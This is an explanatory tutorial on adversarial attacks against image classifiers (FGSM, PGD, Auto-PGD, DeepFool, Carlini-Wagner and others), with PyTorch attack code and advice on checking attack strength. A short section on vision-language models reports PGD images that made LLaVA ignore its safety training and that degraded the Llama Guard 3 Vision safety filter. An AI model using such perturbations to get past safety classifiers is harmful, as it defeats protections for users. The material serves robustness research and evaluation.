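TensorFlow's *Adversarial example using FGSM* attacks a photograph of a Labrador with budgets of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.15. The photograph's pixels run from −1 to 1, so these budgets would be half as large on a scale from 0 to 1.

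A model that withstands FGSM may still be easy to fool. When Goodfellow's group trained a maxout network on FGSM examples as well as ordinary digits, its error rate under the attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) explains that networks trained this way often fail against attacks that take repeated steps. The paper attributes FGSM's weakness to its fixed step of ε, which leaves most of the allowed region unexplored.

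### Why it works: small changes add up

When Goodfellow and colleagues introduced FGSM, they attributed adversarial examples to the nearly linear behaviour of deep networks, which lets tiny pixel changes add up. Designers choose components such as ReLU for this behaviour because it makes training easier. The common explanations at the time were extreme nonlinearity or overfitting.

FGSM's success is evidence for this view, since the attack treats the network as linear. The group also moved an image of a single digit along the attack direction. The logits changed in nearly straight segments, and the network gave wrong labels over a wide, unbroken range of ε. If adversarial examples were rare pockets between correctly classified images, the wrong labels would have appeared and disappeared as ε changed.

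Other tests counted against rival explanations. A combination of twelve networks still got 91.1% of the attacked digits wrong, although averaging should have cancelled any quirks of individual networks. An RBF network, a strongly nonlinear model that responds only to inputs near a learned centre, got 55.4% wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%. However, RBF networks generalise poorly.

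In Goodfellow's calculation, the attack's effect grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected this to the square root of that number, because a layer's weights normally start out smaller when it has more inputs. The predicted vulnerability is therefore about 14 times as high for an ImageNet crop as for an MNIST digit, not 192 times. They proved this square-root growth for untrained networks of most common feedforward designs. In their experiments, the pattern persisted after training, though strong regularisation (penalties that discourage large gradients) weakened it.

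*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* gives a more direct proof for convolutional networks with random weights and two classes. The sketch of the proof has three parts:

- The network's score for a picture is at most some constant a, ignoring its sign.
- The gradient of the score has a length of at least C.
- The gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C.

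The slope therefore stays at 2C/3 or more over that whole distance. An attacker who keeps following the gradient changes the score by at least 2a/C × 2C/3 = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the label flips. The full proof shows that a single gradient step also works, with at least 95% probability. For a typical picture with n values, the step's L2 length is roughly the picture's L2 length divided by √n, which is close to the smallest possible. The proof covers smooth activation functions, but not ReLU or trained networks.

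*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Tiana C., 2026) shows that, for trained networks, a linear approximation built from the weights is enough to compute small adversarial examples without any input gradient. Training against these examples on MNIST takes 8.7 times less computation than a standard scheme with 40 attack steps.

Researchers still disagree about why image size matters. Simon-Gabriel's group blames the classifiers, because extra resolution should make a picture easier to recognise. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) compares the same datasets at different resolutions. On one dataset, the average squared change needed for an untargeted attack fell by a factor of 15 from the smallest images to the largest. The paper leaves open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the structure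 of real images or the networks.

Linearity explains why a tiny change per pixel is enough and why one gradient finds it. It doesn't explain why training gives the network these particular weights, or why repeated steps work better, since a single step would already be optimal if the loss were truly linear. Goodfellow's group suggested that different networks often make the same mistakes because they learn roughly the same linear classifier, but acknowledged that this doesn't account for all of the shared mistakes.

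### Why it works: patterns people don't use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offer a second explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that pictures contain patterns people don't notice but that do predict the label, and that classifiers learn these patterns because they improve accuracy.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero even when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation for each picture. Suppose a faint texture has a strength of +0.02 in almost every photograph of a dog and −0.02 in almost every photograph of a cat. The texture is useful because it predicts the label very well, but it is not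 robust because an attacker who can change its strength by 0.03 can reverse its sign.

The main experiment tested whether adversarial perturbations contain such features:

1. Take a training picture, such as a cat, and choose another class, such as "dog".
2. Add a small perturbation that makes an ordinary classifier answer "dog".
3. Label the altered picture "dog", though a person still sees a cat.
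4. Train a new classifier on a whole dataset of these pictures, then test it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

The new classifier did far better than the 10% that guessing would achieve on CIFAR-10. If the perturbations were meaningless noise, it should have learned nothing about real dogs.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Restricted ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
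| Perturbed toward a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed toward a fixed class for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strictest test. If every cat is labeled "dog" during training, a classifier that relies on visible shape will learn to associate cat shapes with "dog" and get real cats wrong. The 43.7% accuracy must therefore come from the perturbations. The random version isolates their effect slightly less well, because the perturbation may also shift some visible features toward the new label. Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis by Gabriel Goh, which found that this shift contributes only a small amount of accuracy.

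In a second experiment, the group built training pictures that kept mainly the features used by an attack-resistant network. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a fairly robust classifier. When they built the pictures with an ordinary network instead, the classifier had almost no robustness. This is good evidence that a model's vulnerability depends on its training data, not just the training method.

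The explanation also accounts for transfer, the tendency of an example made for one model to fool another, because models trained on similar data can learn the same faint patterns. But it doesn't cover every adversarial example. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool a network but don't transfer, and from which a new classifier can't learn anything useful. The proof that random networks are vulnerable also suggests that the explanation is incomplete, since an untrained network hasn't learned any patterns from data.

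*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes the account as based purely on data, so the account does not explain how a network stores these patterns or how an attack combines them.

### Why it works: features that share space

The superposition explanation concerns how a network stores features. Researchers who study the inside of networks often treat a feature as a direction in a layer's activations, the numbers the layer outputs. A layer with 512 activations can have at most 512 directions at right angles to one another. ResNet-18 computes 1,000 class scores from 512 activations, so some of its directions must overlap. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

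When one feature is active, it also slightly activates any feature whose direction overlaps with its own. Ordinary pictures activate few features at once, so this interference stays small, but an attacker can activate many. The small effects then add up as they do in the linearity argument, but inside the network. If 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1 and the attacker raises each by 0.05, the target rises by 0.25.

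Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. When they made the features rarer in the data, the networks stored more of them and generally became easier to attack. Conversely, training on adversarial examples reduced superposition.

The evidence from real image classifiers is less direct because researchers cannot set how much superposition a classifier has. Gorton and Lewis compared ResNet-18 networks trained to resist attacks of different strengths. They measured how well a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes activations using a few features, could reconstruct each network's activations. The reconstructions were more accurate for the more robust networks, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition.

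They also counted active features in the last group of layers. Ordinary pictures activated 126 on average, and pictures altered by a repeated-step attack activated 351. One-step FGSM examples activated only 128, so the effect the theory predicts is almost absent there. It was clearer in the first layer, where FGSM raised the count from 36 to 46.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used an artificial task in which they could recompute the true label after an attack. When the network had enough dimensions to keep the classes apart, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and their directions closely matched those the theory predicted, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. This match is weaker evidence than it looks because the network was linear, so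 the predicted direction is the gradient of the difference between two class scores, which any gradient attack would roughly follow.

In more informative tests, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image in patches, on CIFAR-10 and varied the number of dimensions before the final layer. They then checked whether overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would affect classes other than the original and the target. The correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions for the ten classes, but only 0.16 with ten dimensions. The two-dimensional networks classified only 58.7% of ordinary images correctly, against 89.3% for the ten-dimensional ones, so the theory worked best on networks that few people would use. Strong weight decay, a common way to keep weights small, produced a similar effect without a deliberate bottleneck. The researchers conclude that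 superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability but not necessary, and that no single explanation covers every case.

The feature and superposition accounts may describe the same process. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) gave toy networks 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. After adversarial training, the networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every level of sparsity tested, which left fewer features to share the space. But the set-up made this outcome likely, because the attack's budget was several times a weak feature's largest possible value. The networks also reconstructed their inputs instead of classifying them, and Elimadi proposes testing real models next.

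## Attacking with many steps

FGSM sets its direction from the slope at the original picture, then moves the full distance ε. If the slope changes along the way, the attack can fail. An attack that takes several small steps can recompute the slope after each one.

### Where one step fails

Suppose an attacker may change a single number, δ, by up to 0.3. The correct class's lead is its logit minus the highest other logit, and the label flips once the lead drops below zero. Let the lead be

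0.03 − 0.6δ + 2δ²

| δ | Lead | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030 | −0.6 |
| 0.05 | 0.005 | −0.4 |
| 0.10 | −0.010 | −0.2 |
| 0.15 | −0.015 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.030 | +0.6 |

At δ = 0, the lead is 0.03 and its slope is −0.6. If the slope stayed constant, a full step to δ = 0.3 would bring the lead to −0.15. But the slope flattens and then becomes positive, so the full step leaves the lead at 0.03. Two steps of 0.05 from δ = 0 bring it to −0.01, and the attack succeeds.

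The label is wrong for every δ between 0.063 and 0.237. FGSM would succeed with a budget of 0.1, but with 0.3 it overshoots the whole range, so a tester who ran only FGSM at 0.3 would wrongly count this picture as robust.

Something similar happens with real photographs, which may be why FGSM's error rate on ImageNet barely rose between budgets of 2 and 32 brightness levels. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked Inception v3, a pretrained classifier, on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Repeated small steps lowered accuracy more than one full step at every budget below 48 levels. The one-step attack brought accuracy close to zero only at 128 levels, where people can't recognise the pictures either.

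### The basic iterative method and PGD

Kurakin and colleagues' basic iterative method starts from the original picture and repeats FGSM with steps smaller than ε. After each step, it clips every pixel value to stay within ε of the original value and inside the valid range. They changed each value by one level per step and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. That gives 10 steps when ε is 8 levels and 20 when it is 16, enough for a pixel value to reach the ε limit.

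Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, usually begins at a random point inside the budget. "Projected" refers to pulling the picture back into the budget when a step takes it outside. Under an L∞ budget, projection clips each pixel's change to between −ε and ε. Under an L2 budget, it shrinks any perturbation longer than ε to length ε without changing its direction. If ε is 0.25, for example, (0.3, 0.4) becomes (0.15, 0.2).

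The code below runs the L∞ version and expects the same kind of model as the FGSM code.

```python
def margin(logits, y):
    right = logits.gather(1, y[:, None]).squeeze(1)
    wrong = logits.scatter(1, y[:, None], -float("inf")).max(1).values
    return wrong - right

def pgd(model, x, y, eps, step, steps):
    best = x.clone()
    best_loss = torch.full((len(x),), -float("inf"), device=x.device)
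    noise = torch.empty_like(x).uniform_(-eps, eps)
    x_adv = (x + noise).clamp(0, 1)                            # 1
    for _ in range(steps + 1):
        x_adv = x_adv.detach().requires_grad_(True)
        loss = margin(model(x_adv), y)                         # 2
        better = loss > best_loss
        best[better] = x_adv.detach()[better]                  # 3
        best_loss[better] = loss.detach()[better]
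        grad, = torch.autograd.grad(loss.sum(), x_adv)
        x_adv = x_adv + step * grad.sign()                     # 4
        x_adv = torch.min(torch.max(x_adv, x - eps), x + eps)  # 5
        x_adv = x_adv.clamp(0, 1)                              # 6
    return best
```

1. Start at a random point inside the budget.
2. Compute the loss for each picture. Here it is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, so a positive value means the label is wrong.
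3. Save any picture that beats the best one so far.
4. Take a small sign step uphill.
5. Project the result back onto the budget.
6. Clip the values to the range 0 to 1.

The loop runs one extra time so that it also scores the picture after the last step. Clipping can't push a picture outside the budget, because the original is a valid picture and clipping only moves values closer to it.

The one-variable example shows why step 3 matters. With a step size of 0.2, the attack moves to δ = 0.2, where it succeeds. The slope there is positive, so the next step moves back to 0, where the attack fails, and it then alternates between the two. If the attack returns the last picture, it succeeds only when the number of steps is odd.

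With cross-entropy, the picture with the highest loss may not be the best one to save. If a model gives the correct class a probability of 0.4 and two others 0.3 each, the loss is 0.92 and the model still picks the correct class. If it gives the correct class 0.45 and another 0.55, the loss is only 0.80, but the model picks the wrong class. An attack that uses cross-entropy should therefore save a misclassified picture over a correctly classified one, even if the misclassified picture has a lower loss.

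For a targeted attack, the loop lowers the loss on the chosen label. Kurakin and colleagues used this on ImageNet because untargeted attacks often produced uninteresting mistakes, such as confusing two breeds of sled dog. They targeted the class with the lowest predicted probability for each photograph, and the network misclassified most photographs even at fairly small budgets.

### Step size, number of steps and restarts

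If the step size is too large, the attack keeps jumping over the region where it would succeed. In the example, an attack with a step size of 0.3 moves back and forth between 0 and 0.3 forever. A step size of 0.001 reaches the region, but takes 64 steps.

The step size times the number of steps should also be at least 2ε, because a pixel that starts at one edge of the budget may need to move that far to reach the other. When Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attacks with a budget of 8 levels, their training attack took seven steps of 2 levels. That covers 14 levels, slightly less than the 16 between the edges. The network's accuracy was 56.1% under one step of FGSM, 50.0% under the seven-step attack and 45.8% when the attack was extended to 20 steps.

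Beyond a certain point, adding more steps of the same size helps little. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps with seven step sizes, from 2ε down to ε/100. The loss levelled off after a few steps except with very small step sizes, which didn't end up with better results. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength. A step size of ε/4 is a sensible default, since it was the most successful of the three they compared across 43 models.

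A restart runs the attack again from another random point, and the tester counts a picture as fooled if any run succeeds. Mądry and colleagues measured how much restarts help against an attack-resistant MNIST network with 98.8% clean accuracy. The budget was 0.3 and the step size 0.01.

| Attack | Gradients per picture | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
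| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 runs | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 runs | 2,000 | 89.3% |

The attack in the last row takes 20 times as much computing time as a single run of 100 steps and lowers accuracy by another 2.5 points. One run is enough for debugging, but the extra computing time is worthwhile when reporting a robustness figure that others will rely on.

They also started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test pictures. The perturbations it found were far apart, typically at nearly right angles to one another, but their final losses were very similar. Mądry's group took this as a sign that PGD does nearly as well as any gradient-based attack can, and conjectured that a network that resists PGD will resist all such attacks. The conjecture assumes that the gradients carry useful information, and whether they do depends on the loss.

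### Which loss to raise

Cross-entropy is the usual loss, but its gradient can vanish when the logits are very large, as in the SecML-Torch example. The code above uses the logit margin, which avoids the softmax, so its gradient doesn't vanish when the model is confident. That gradient still depends on the scale of the logits, so it could vanish if they are extremely small.

Croce and Hein designed the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) to remove this dependence. It divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits:

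DLR = (highest wrong logit − correct logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves the predicted label and the DLR loss unchanged. The table shows the effect on all three losses for the toy picture of a 3, which had logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1.

| Loss | Original logits | Logits × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.417 | 0 after rounding |
| Logit margin | −1.0 | −100 |
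| DLR | −0.53 | −0.53 |

For a correctly classified picture, DLR lies between −1 and 0. The denominator also steers the attack towards pictures where the top two classes are nearly tied and the third is well behind, so the prediction is close to changing. The loss needs at least three classes, and its targeted version needs four.

The choice of loss can decide the outcome of a test. One CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's comparison had a clean accuracy of 81.30%. Under an attack on cross-entropy, its accuracy was still 79.67%, which would make it one of the most robust models of its time. An attack on DLR with five restarts cut that to 44.50%, and nine targeted runs, one for each wrong class, cut it to 41.16%. Nearly every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero, and dividing the logits by a constant also made the cross-entropy attack far more effective.

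### Auto-PGD

Auto-PGD, also by Croce and Hein, adjusts its step size automatically, so the tester chooses only the number of steps and the loss. The attack starts with a step of 2ε, the full width of the allowed perturbation range, and halves it whenever progress stalls.

It checks progress at fixed points in the run. With 100 steps, the checks come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the attack has a long time to explore before the checks become frequent. At each one, it halves the step if either of these is true:

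- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
- The attack kept its step size at the last check, and the best loss hasn't improved since then.

After halving the step size, the attack returns to the best picture so far and continues from there. It therefore searches more widely with 1,000 steps than with 100.

Auto-PGD also uses momentum, which means carrying over part of the previous move. Each new move is 75% of the move PGD would make plus 25% of the previous one. Dong and colleagues showed in 2018 that momentum can steady an attack's direction and make it more effective, according to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026), a study of PGD's path.

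The one-variable example shows why the blend helps. The budget is 0.3, so the first step size is 0.6. Plain PGD with that step would go from 0 to 0.3, then to −0.3, and bounce between the edges without ever succeeding. Auto-PGD also goes to 0.3 first. For the second move, PGD would go down by 0.6 and the last move went up by 0.3, so the blend is

0.75 × (−0.6) + 0.25 × 0.3 = −0.375

which leads to δ = −0.075. The third move, computed the same way, leads to δ = 0.1125, where the lead is −0.012 and the label has flipped.

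Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 models trained to resist L∞ attacks. The table gives the average robust accuracy for Auto-PGD and for the version of PGD that most often did best. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Loss | PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | Auto-PGD | Models where Auto-PGD beat all six |
|---|---|---|---|
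| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% | 32 |
| Logit margin | 50.42% | 49.46% | 37 |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% | 35 |

Changing the loss helped more than changing the step rule. Switching from cross-entropy to either of the other losses lowered the average by four to five points, while switching to Auto-PGD lowered it by one or two. The margin and DLR losses performed similarly on average, but on individual models the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. For L2 attacks, the choice of loss made little difference.

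Auto-PGD did worse than constant-step PGD mainly on models where a step of 2ε worked best. Croce and Hein attribute this to gradient masking, which makes the gradient misleading, so large steps can find adversarial examples that smaller steps miss.

### Looking for the smallest change

Unlike PGD, minimum-norm attacks don't need a budget in advance. The oldest practical one after Szegedy's is DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard introduced in 2016.

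DeepFool treats the network as linear near the current picture and moves to where the linear version would change its answer. If the correct class leads by m and the gradient of that lead is g, the shortest L2 step that brings the lead to zero is

δ = −m · g / ‖g‖₂²

with a length of m/‖g‖₂. The four-pixel "cat" from the FGSM section had a score of 0.2 and weights (1, −2, 3, −1), whose squares sum to 15. The step is therefore (−0.013, +0.027, −0.040, +0.013), with a length of 0.052. That is about half the length of the sign step used there.

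With more than two classes, DeepFool computes m/‖g‖₂ for each wrong class and moves towards the nearest boundary, which may not be the runner-up's. If "dog" is behind by 1.0 and the gradient of that gap has length 10, its boundary is 0.1 away. If "fox" is behind by 2.0 but the gradient has length 40, its boundary is only 0.05 away, so the attack moves towards "fox". DeepFool needs a gradient for every class it considers, which takes a lot of computation with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so implementations often consider only the few most likely ones.

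Because a real network is nonlinear, DeepFool repeats the calculation after each move. In the one-variable example, it moves to 0.05, then 0.0625, then 0.0634, where the boundary lies. It approaches from the correctly classified side, so implementations add a small extra step to cross the boundary. The method is fast, but it stops at the first success and doesn't look for a smaller perturbation.

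The Carlini and Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, does keep looking. In its L2 form it aims at a chosen class t and minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(highest other logit − logit of t, 0)

The first term keeps the perturbation small. The second is positive until t has the highest logit, then zero, so it doesn't push the model to be more confident than necessary. An optional parameter, κ, requires t's logit to exceed all others by at least κ, which makes the wrong answer more confident but requires a larger change.

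The constant c sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. In the one-variable example, with the lead as the second term, c = 0.1 gives δ = 0.025, and the label stays correct because keeping the perturbation small outweighs changing the label. At c = 0.4, the minimum moves to the boundary at 0.063. In theory any larger c gives the same answer, but in practice gradient descent moves too quickly towards the wrong label and ends up with a larger perturbation than necessary. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but the perturbations grew as c increased. They therefore search for the smallest c that works, using 20 rounds of a modified binary search with up to 10,000 steps each.

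The attack keeps pixels valid by writing each one as (tanh(w) + 1)/2, which always lies between 0 and 1, and adjusting w instead of the pixel. It avoids clipping because clipping can disrupt optimisers whose updates depend on earlier steps, such as Adam, which the attack uses.

Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of the second term on 1,000 MNIST attacks. With randomly chosen target classes, the difference between logits succeeded every time, while the same difference between probabilities succeeded 44% of the time. Cross-entropy also always succeeded, but its perturbations were about 25% longer on average. They explain that a loss based on probabilities is almost flat around an ordinary picture, with a typical slope of about one millionth, and steep near the boundary, with a slope of about a half. A value of c large enough to move the attack away from the original picture is therefore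 far too large near the boundary.

Defensive distillation, a training method meant to protect networks, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attacks succeeded on 100% of pictures. Distillation had mostly made the networks' logits larger, which left gradients too small for the earlier attacks to use but didn't move the decision boundaries much.

Two later attacks avoid the search for c. DDN (decoupled direction and norm), which Rony, Hafemann and colleagues published in 2019, keeps a working radius for the L2 perturbation. At each step, the attack uses the gradient to update the perturbation's direction, then rescales the perturbation to that radius. If the perturbed image fools the model, the attack shrinks the radius by a few percent; otherwise, it increases the radius. The image soon stays near the decision boundary while the direction keeps improving.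 The attack returns the smallest perturbation that fooled the model.

FMN (fast minimum-norm), by Pintor, Roli and colleagues (2021), extends the idea to other norms, including L∞. Until it first succeeds, it uses the lead and the slope to estimate the distance to the boundary, much as DeepFool does. After that, it adjusts the radius by smaller and smaller amounts.

### What each attack costs

Nearly all the computing time goes into forward passes, which produce the logits, and backward passes, which produce the gradient. FGSM needs one of each per picture, and PGD needs one of each per step. At full length, the Carlini and Wagner search takes up to 200,000 of each for one picture and one target class. Most of these passes are a precaution, since Adam usually came within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000 of the 10,000 steps.

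Cinà and colleagues compared attacks on five CIFAR-10 models, allowing at most 2,000 forward and backward passes combined per picture. They scored each attack on how close its perturbations came to the smallest found by any attack in the comparison, with 100% as a perfect match. To put PGD-style attacks on the same scale, they ran each one at several perturbation budgets and narrowed in on the smallest that worked. The scores are for the best or worst implementation they found of each attack, so they partly reflect the code.

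| Attack | Norm | Forward passes | Backward passes | Pictures fooled at any size | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | L2 | 256 | 255 | 98.6% | 40.6% |
| FMN | L2 | 998 | 998 | 99.5% | 90.8% |
| DDN | L2 | 998 | 998 | 100% | 92.9% |
| Auto-PGD | L2 | 775 | 755 | 100% | 92.9% |
| FGSM | L∞ | 40 | 20 | 97.6% | 62.9% |
| Carlini and Wagner | L∞ | 1,321 | 640 | 86.2% | 62.5% |
| Basic iterative method | L∞ | 999 | 989 | 99.9% | 94.6% |
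| Auto-PGD | L∞ | 775 | 755 | 100% | 97.5% |

DeepFool uses about a quarter of DDN's passes, but its perturbations are much further from the best known. The Carlini and Wagner result comes from the L∞ version of the attack, run for a small fraction of its usual number of steps, so it is weak evidence of how the L2 version performs with its full number of steps. None of the attacks that ranked first used a fixed step size.

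A single 100-step Auto-PGD run measures robust accuracy at one stated budget with about 100 passes of each kind, fewer than any other search in the table except FGSM. DDN or FMN is better for measuring accuracy at every budget, because one run looks for the smallest successful change to each picture.

### Following PGD step by step

Robust accuracy reflects only how the attack ended. Durgule recorded every step of PGD to see whether the path gives extra information about a model's robustness. The test used Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 grayscale pictures of clothing, and three copies of a small convolutional network. One had ordinary training, and the other two also trained on PGD examples, with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 respectively. The attack took 20 steps of ε/4, with three restarts for the accuracy figures below.

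| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| PGD, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Durgule traced the path of one attack run at ε = 0.1 on 3,000 correctly classified pictures per model. The ordinary network misclassified most pictures after the first step. The loss levelled off before the 20th step for all three networks, which suggests that 20 steps of this size were enough for a single run.

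The study also measured how closely the directions of successive gradients matched, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (the same). At the first step, the average was 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2. Because the gradient changed direction more on the second network, recomputing it could help an attack most there.

Durgule's main conclusion is that the average loss along the path doesn't indicate how robust a model is. The two attack-trained networks ended with similar losses, 0.388 and 0.440, although their robust accuracies at ε = 0.2 differ by 60 points. But the losses come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the robust accuracies differ by only 2.3 points, so the losses should be similar. A fair test would also compare the losses at ε = 0.2.

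The study favours another measure, the step at which each picture first fails, and reports that it separates the networks clearly. This claim is also hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures. At ε = 0.1, roughly 85% of the pictures that the first attack-trained network classified correctly survived all 20 steps even with restarts, against 89% for the second. The experiment also covers only one dataset and one small network design. Recording the failure step is still useful, because if many pictures fail only in the last few steps, the attack probably needs more steps.

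### PGD on vision-language models

PGD also works on models that generate text answers to questions about pictures. The model assigns a probability to each word of an answer, so the loss can be the cross-entropy summed over those words. Backpropagation through the language model and the image encoder computes the gradient with respect to the pixels. The rest of the algorithm stays the same, though each step takes far more computation than on a small classifier.

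*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, December 2025) tested an untargeted L∞ attack on two models with downloadable weights, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision. The test used 500 questions from VQA v2, a standard collection of questions about photographs, and the attack changed only the picture. The number of steps ranged from 5 at the smallest budget to 30 at the largest.

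| Budget | LLaVA accuracy | Llama accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.4% | 42.8% |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 36.2% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 33.0% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 37.4% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 31.4% |

LLaVA lost up to 36 points and Llama only about 10, so Fox and colleagues consider Llama more robust in relative terms. They suggest that Llama's more elaborate link between image and language, or its much larger training set, may explain the difference.

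The numbers don't support that comparison well. Llama's accuracy without an attack was only 42.8%, so it had fewer correct answers to lose. Meta reports 75.2% on the full dataset, and Fox and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to their own set-up, such as the prompt format.

The attack itself also looks weak. Llama scored 4.4 points higher at 128/255 than at 8/255, even though the larger budget allows every change the smaller one does. That difference is only slightly more than the paper's sampling error of 3 to 4 points, so chance may explain it. The result at 255/255 is stronger evidence, because that budget lets an attacker replace the photograph with any other picture, and LLaVA still answered 51.4% of the questions correctly. Accuracy wouldn't fall to zero even under a perfect attack, since some questions are easy to guess without looking and the scoring accepted any answer that contained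 a correct one. Without a test on blank pictures, nobody can tell how much of the remaining accuracy comes from guessing and how much from a poor search.

Other results that Fox and colleagues cite suggest that a stronger search would have found more. Schlarmann and Hein (2023) controlled the captions of OpenFlamingo, another open model, with a budget of just 1/255. Bailey and colleagues (2023) used a targeted form of PGD to make an earlier LLaVA model produce chosen text or ignore its safety training, with success rates above 80%. Meta's researchers attacked the company's own Llama Guard 3 Vision, which screens images and text for harmful content. PGD with a budget of 8/255 raised the share of harmful content it misclassified from 21% to 70%.

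## Checking that the attack is as strong as it should be

A failed attack may only reflect a poor search, so testers need to check the attack before they draw conclusions about the model.

### Scoring an attack

Suppose two attacks each look for the smallest L∞ change that fools a model on each of five pictures. The table gives the sizes they find, in brightness steps out of 255. Picture A counts as zero because the model gets it wrong without any attack.

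| Picture | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 4 |
| D | 6 | 9 |
| E | 8 | 8 |

Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that the model still classifies correctly at a given budget. With a budget of 4, Attack 2 fools B and C. The model is right only on D and E, so its robust accuracy is 40%.

An attack's success rate depends on whether it includes pictures that the model already got wrong. Suppose a model gets one of five pictures wrong before the attack, and the attack makes it get two more wrong. Cinà and colleagues include the picture that was already wrong, which gives three out of five, or 60%. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) leaves it out, which gives two out of four, or 50%. Including such pictures makes an inaccurate model look easier to attack, so testers should say which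 definition they use.

Zimmerli and colleagues also estimated the success rate from overall accuracy before and after an attack, without tracking individual pictures. Across 36 models and 19 attacks, the estimate was about 3 percentage points too low on average, because an attack sometimes makes the model correctly classify a picture it had got wrong.

The median perturbation size is the middle value in each column, which is 4 for both attacks. A curve of robust accuracy against budget gives more information. For Attack 2, the curve starts at the clean accuracy of 80%, then drops to 60% at a budget of 3, 40% at 4, 20% at 8 and zero at 9. Attack 1 also leaves the model with 40% accuracy at a budget of 4, but at a budget of 6 it leaves the model with 20%, while Attack 2 still leaves it with 40%. For this reason, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that success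 at a single budget is a poor basis for general conclusions.

### Sanity checks

Some results are impossible on any model if the attack works properly. Each row below gives a condition that should always hold and the usual fault when it doesn't.

| What should happen | Usual fault if it doesn't |
|---|---|
| A budget of zero leaves clean accuracy unchanged | Clipping or normalisation alters the pictures |
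| A huge budget brings accuracy to zero | The gradients are useless, or the code returns the original picture |
| A larger budget never raises accuracy | The step size doesn't suit the larger budget |
| More steps never raise accuracy | The code returns the last picture instead of the best one |
| A white-box attack beats a black-box attack | The model masks its gradients |

With an L∞ budget of 1, the attacker can use any picture, so an adversarial example exists unless the model gives every picture the same label. Some published code still fails to bring accuracy to zero. Cinà and colleagues ran an attack that starts from a misclassified picture and works back towards the original. The version in Foolbox, an attack library, succeeded on only 38% to 43% of CIFAR-10 pictures, even with no limit on the size of the change. That shortfall must come from the attack or the way it ran, not from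 the models' robustness.

Accuracy rose with the budget in the Llama 3.2 Vision test described earlier. Random starting points can also cause small reversals like this, which a tester can reduce by running more restarts.

If accuracy is still falling as the tester adds steps, the attack hasn't converged. The tester should keep adding steps until accuracy levels off, then try other step sizes and losses, because accuracy can level off even when a stronger attack would lower it further.

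A white-box attacker has all the information a black-box attacker has and can ignore the gradients, so a white-box attack should be at least as strong. If a black-box attack does better at the same budget, the white-box attack is missing adversarial examples. Two convenient black-box attacks for this check are transferring adversarial examples from another network and Square Attack, which changes random squares of the picture and keeps the changes that help.

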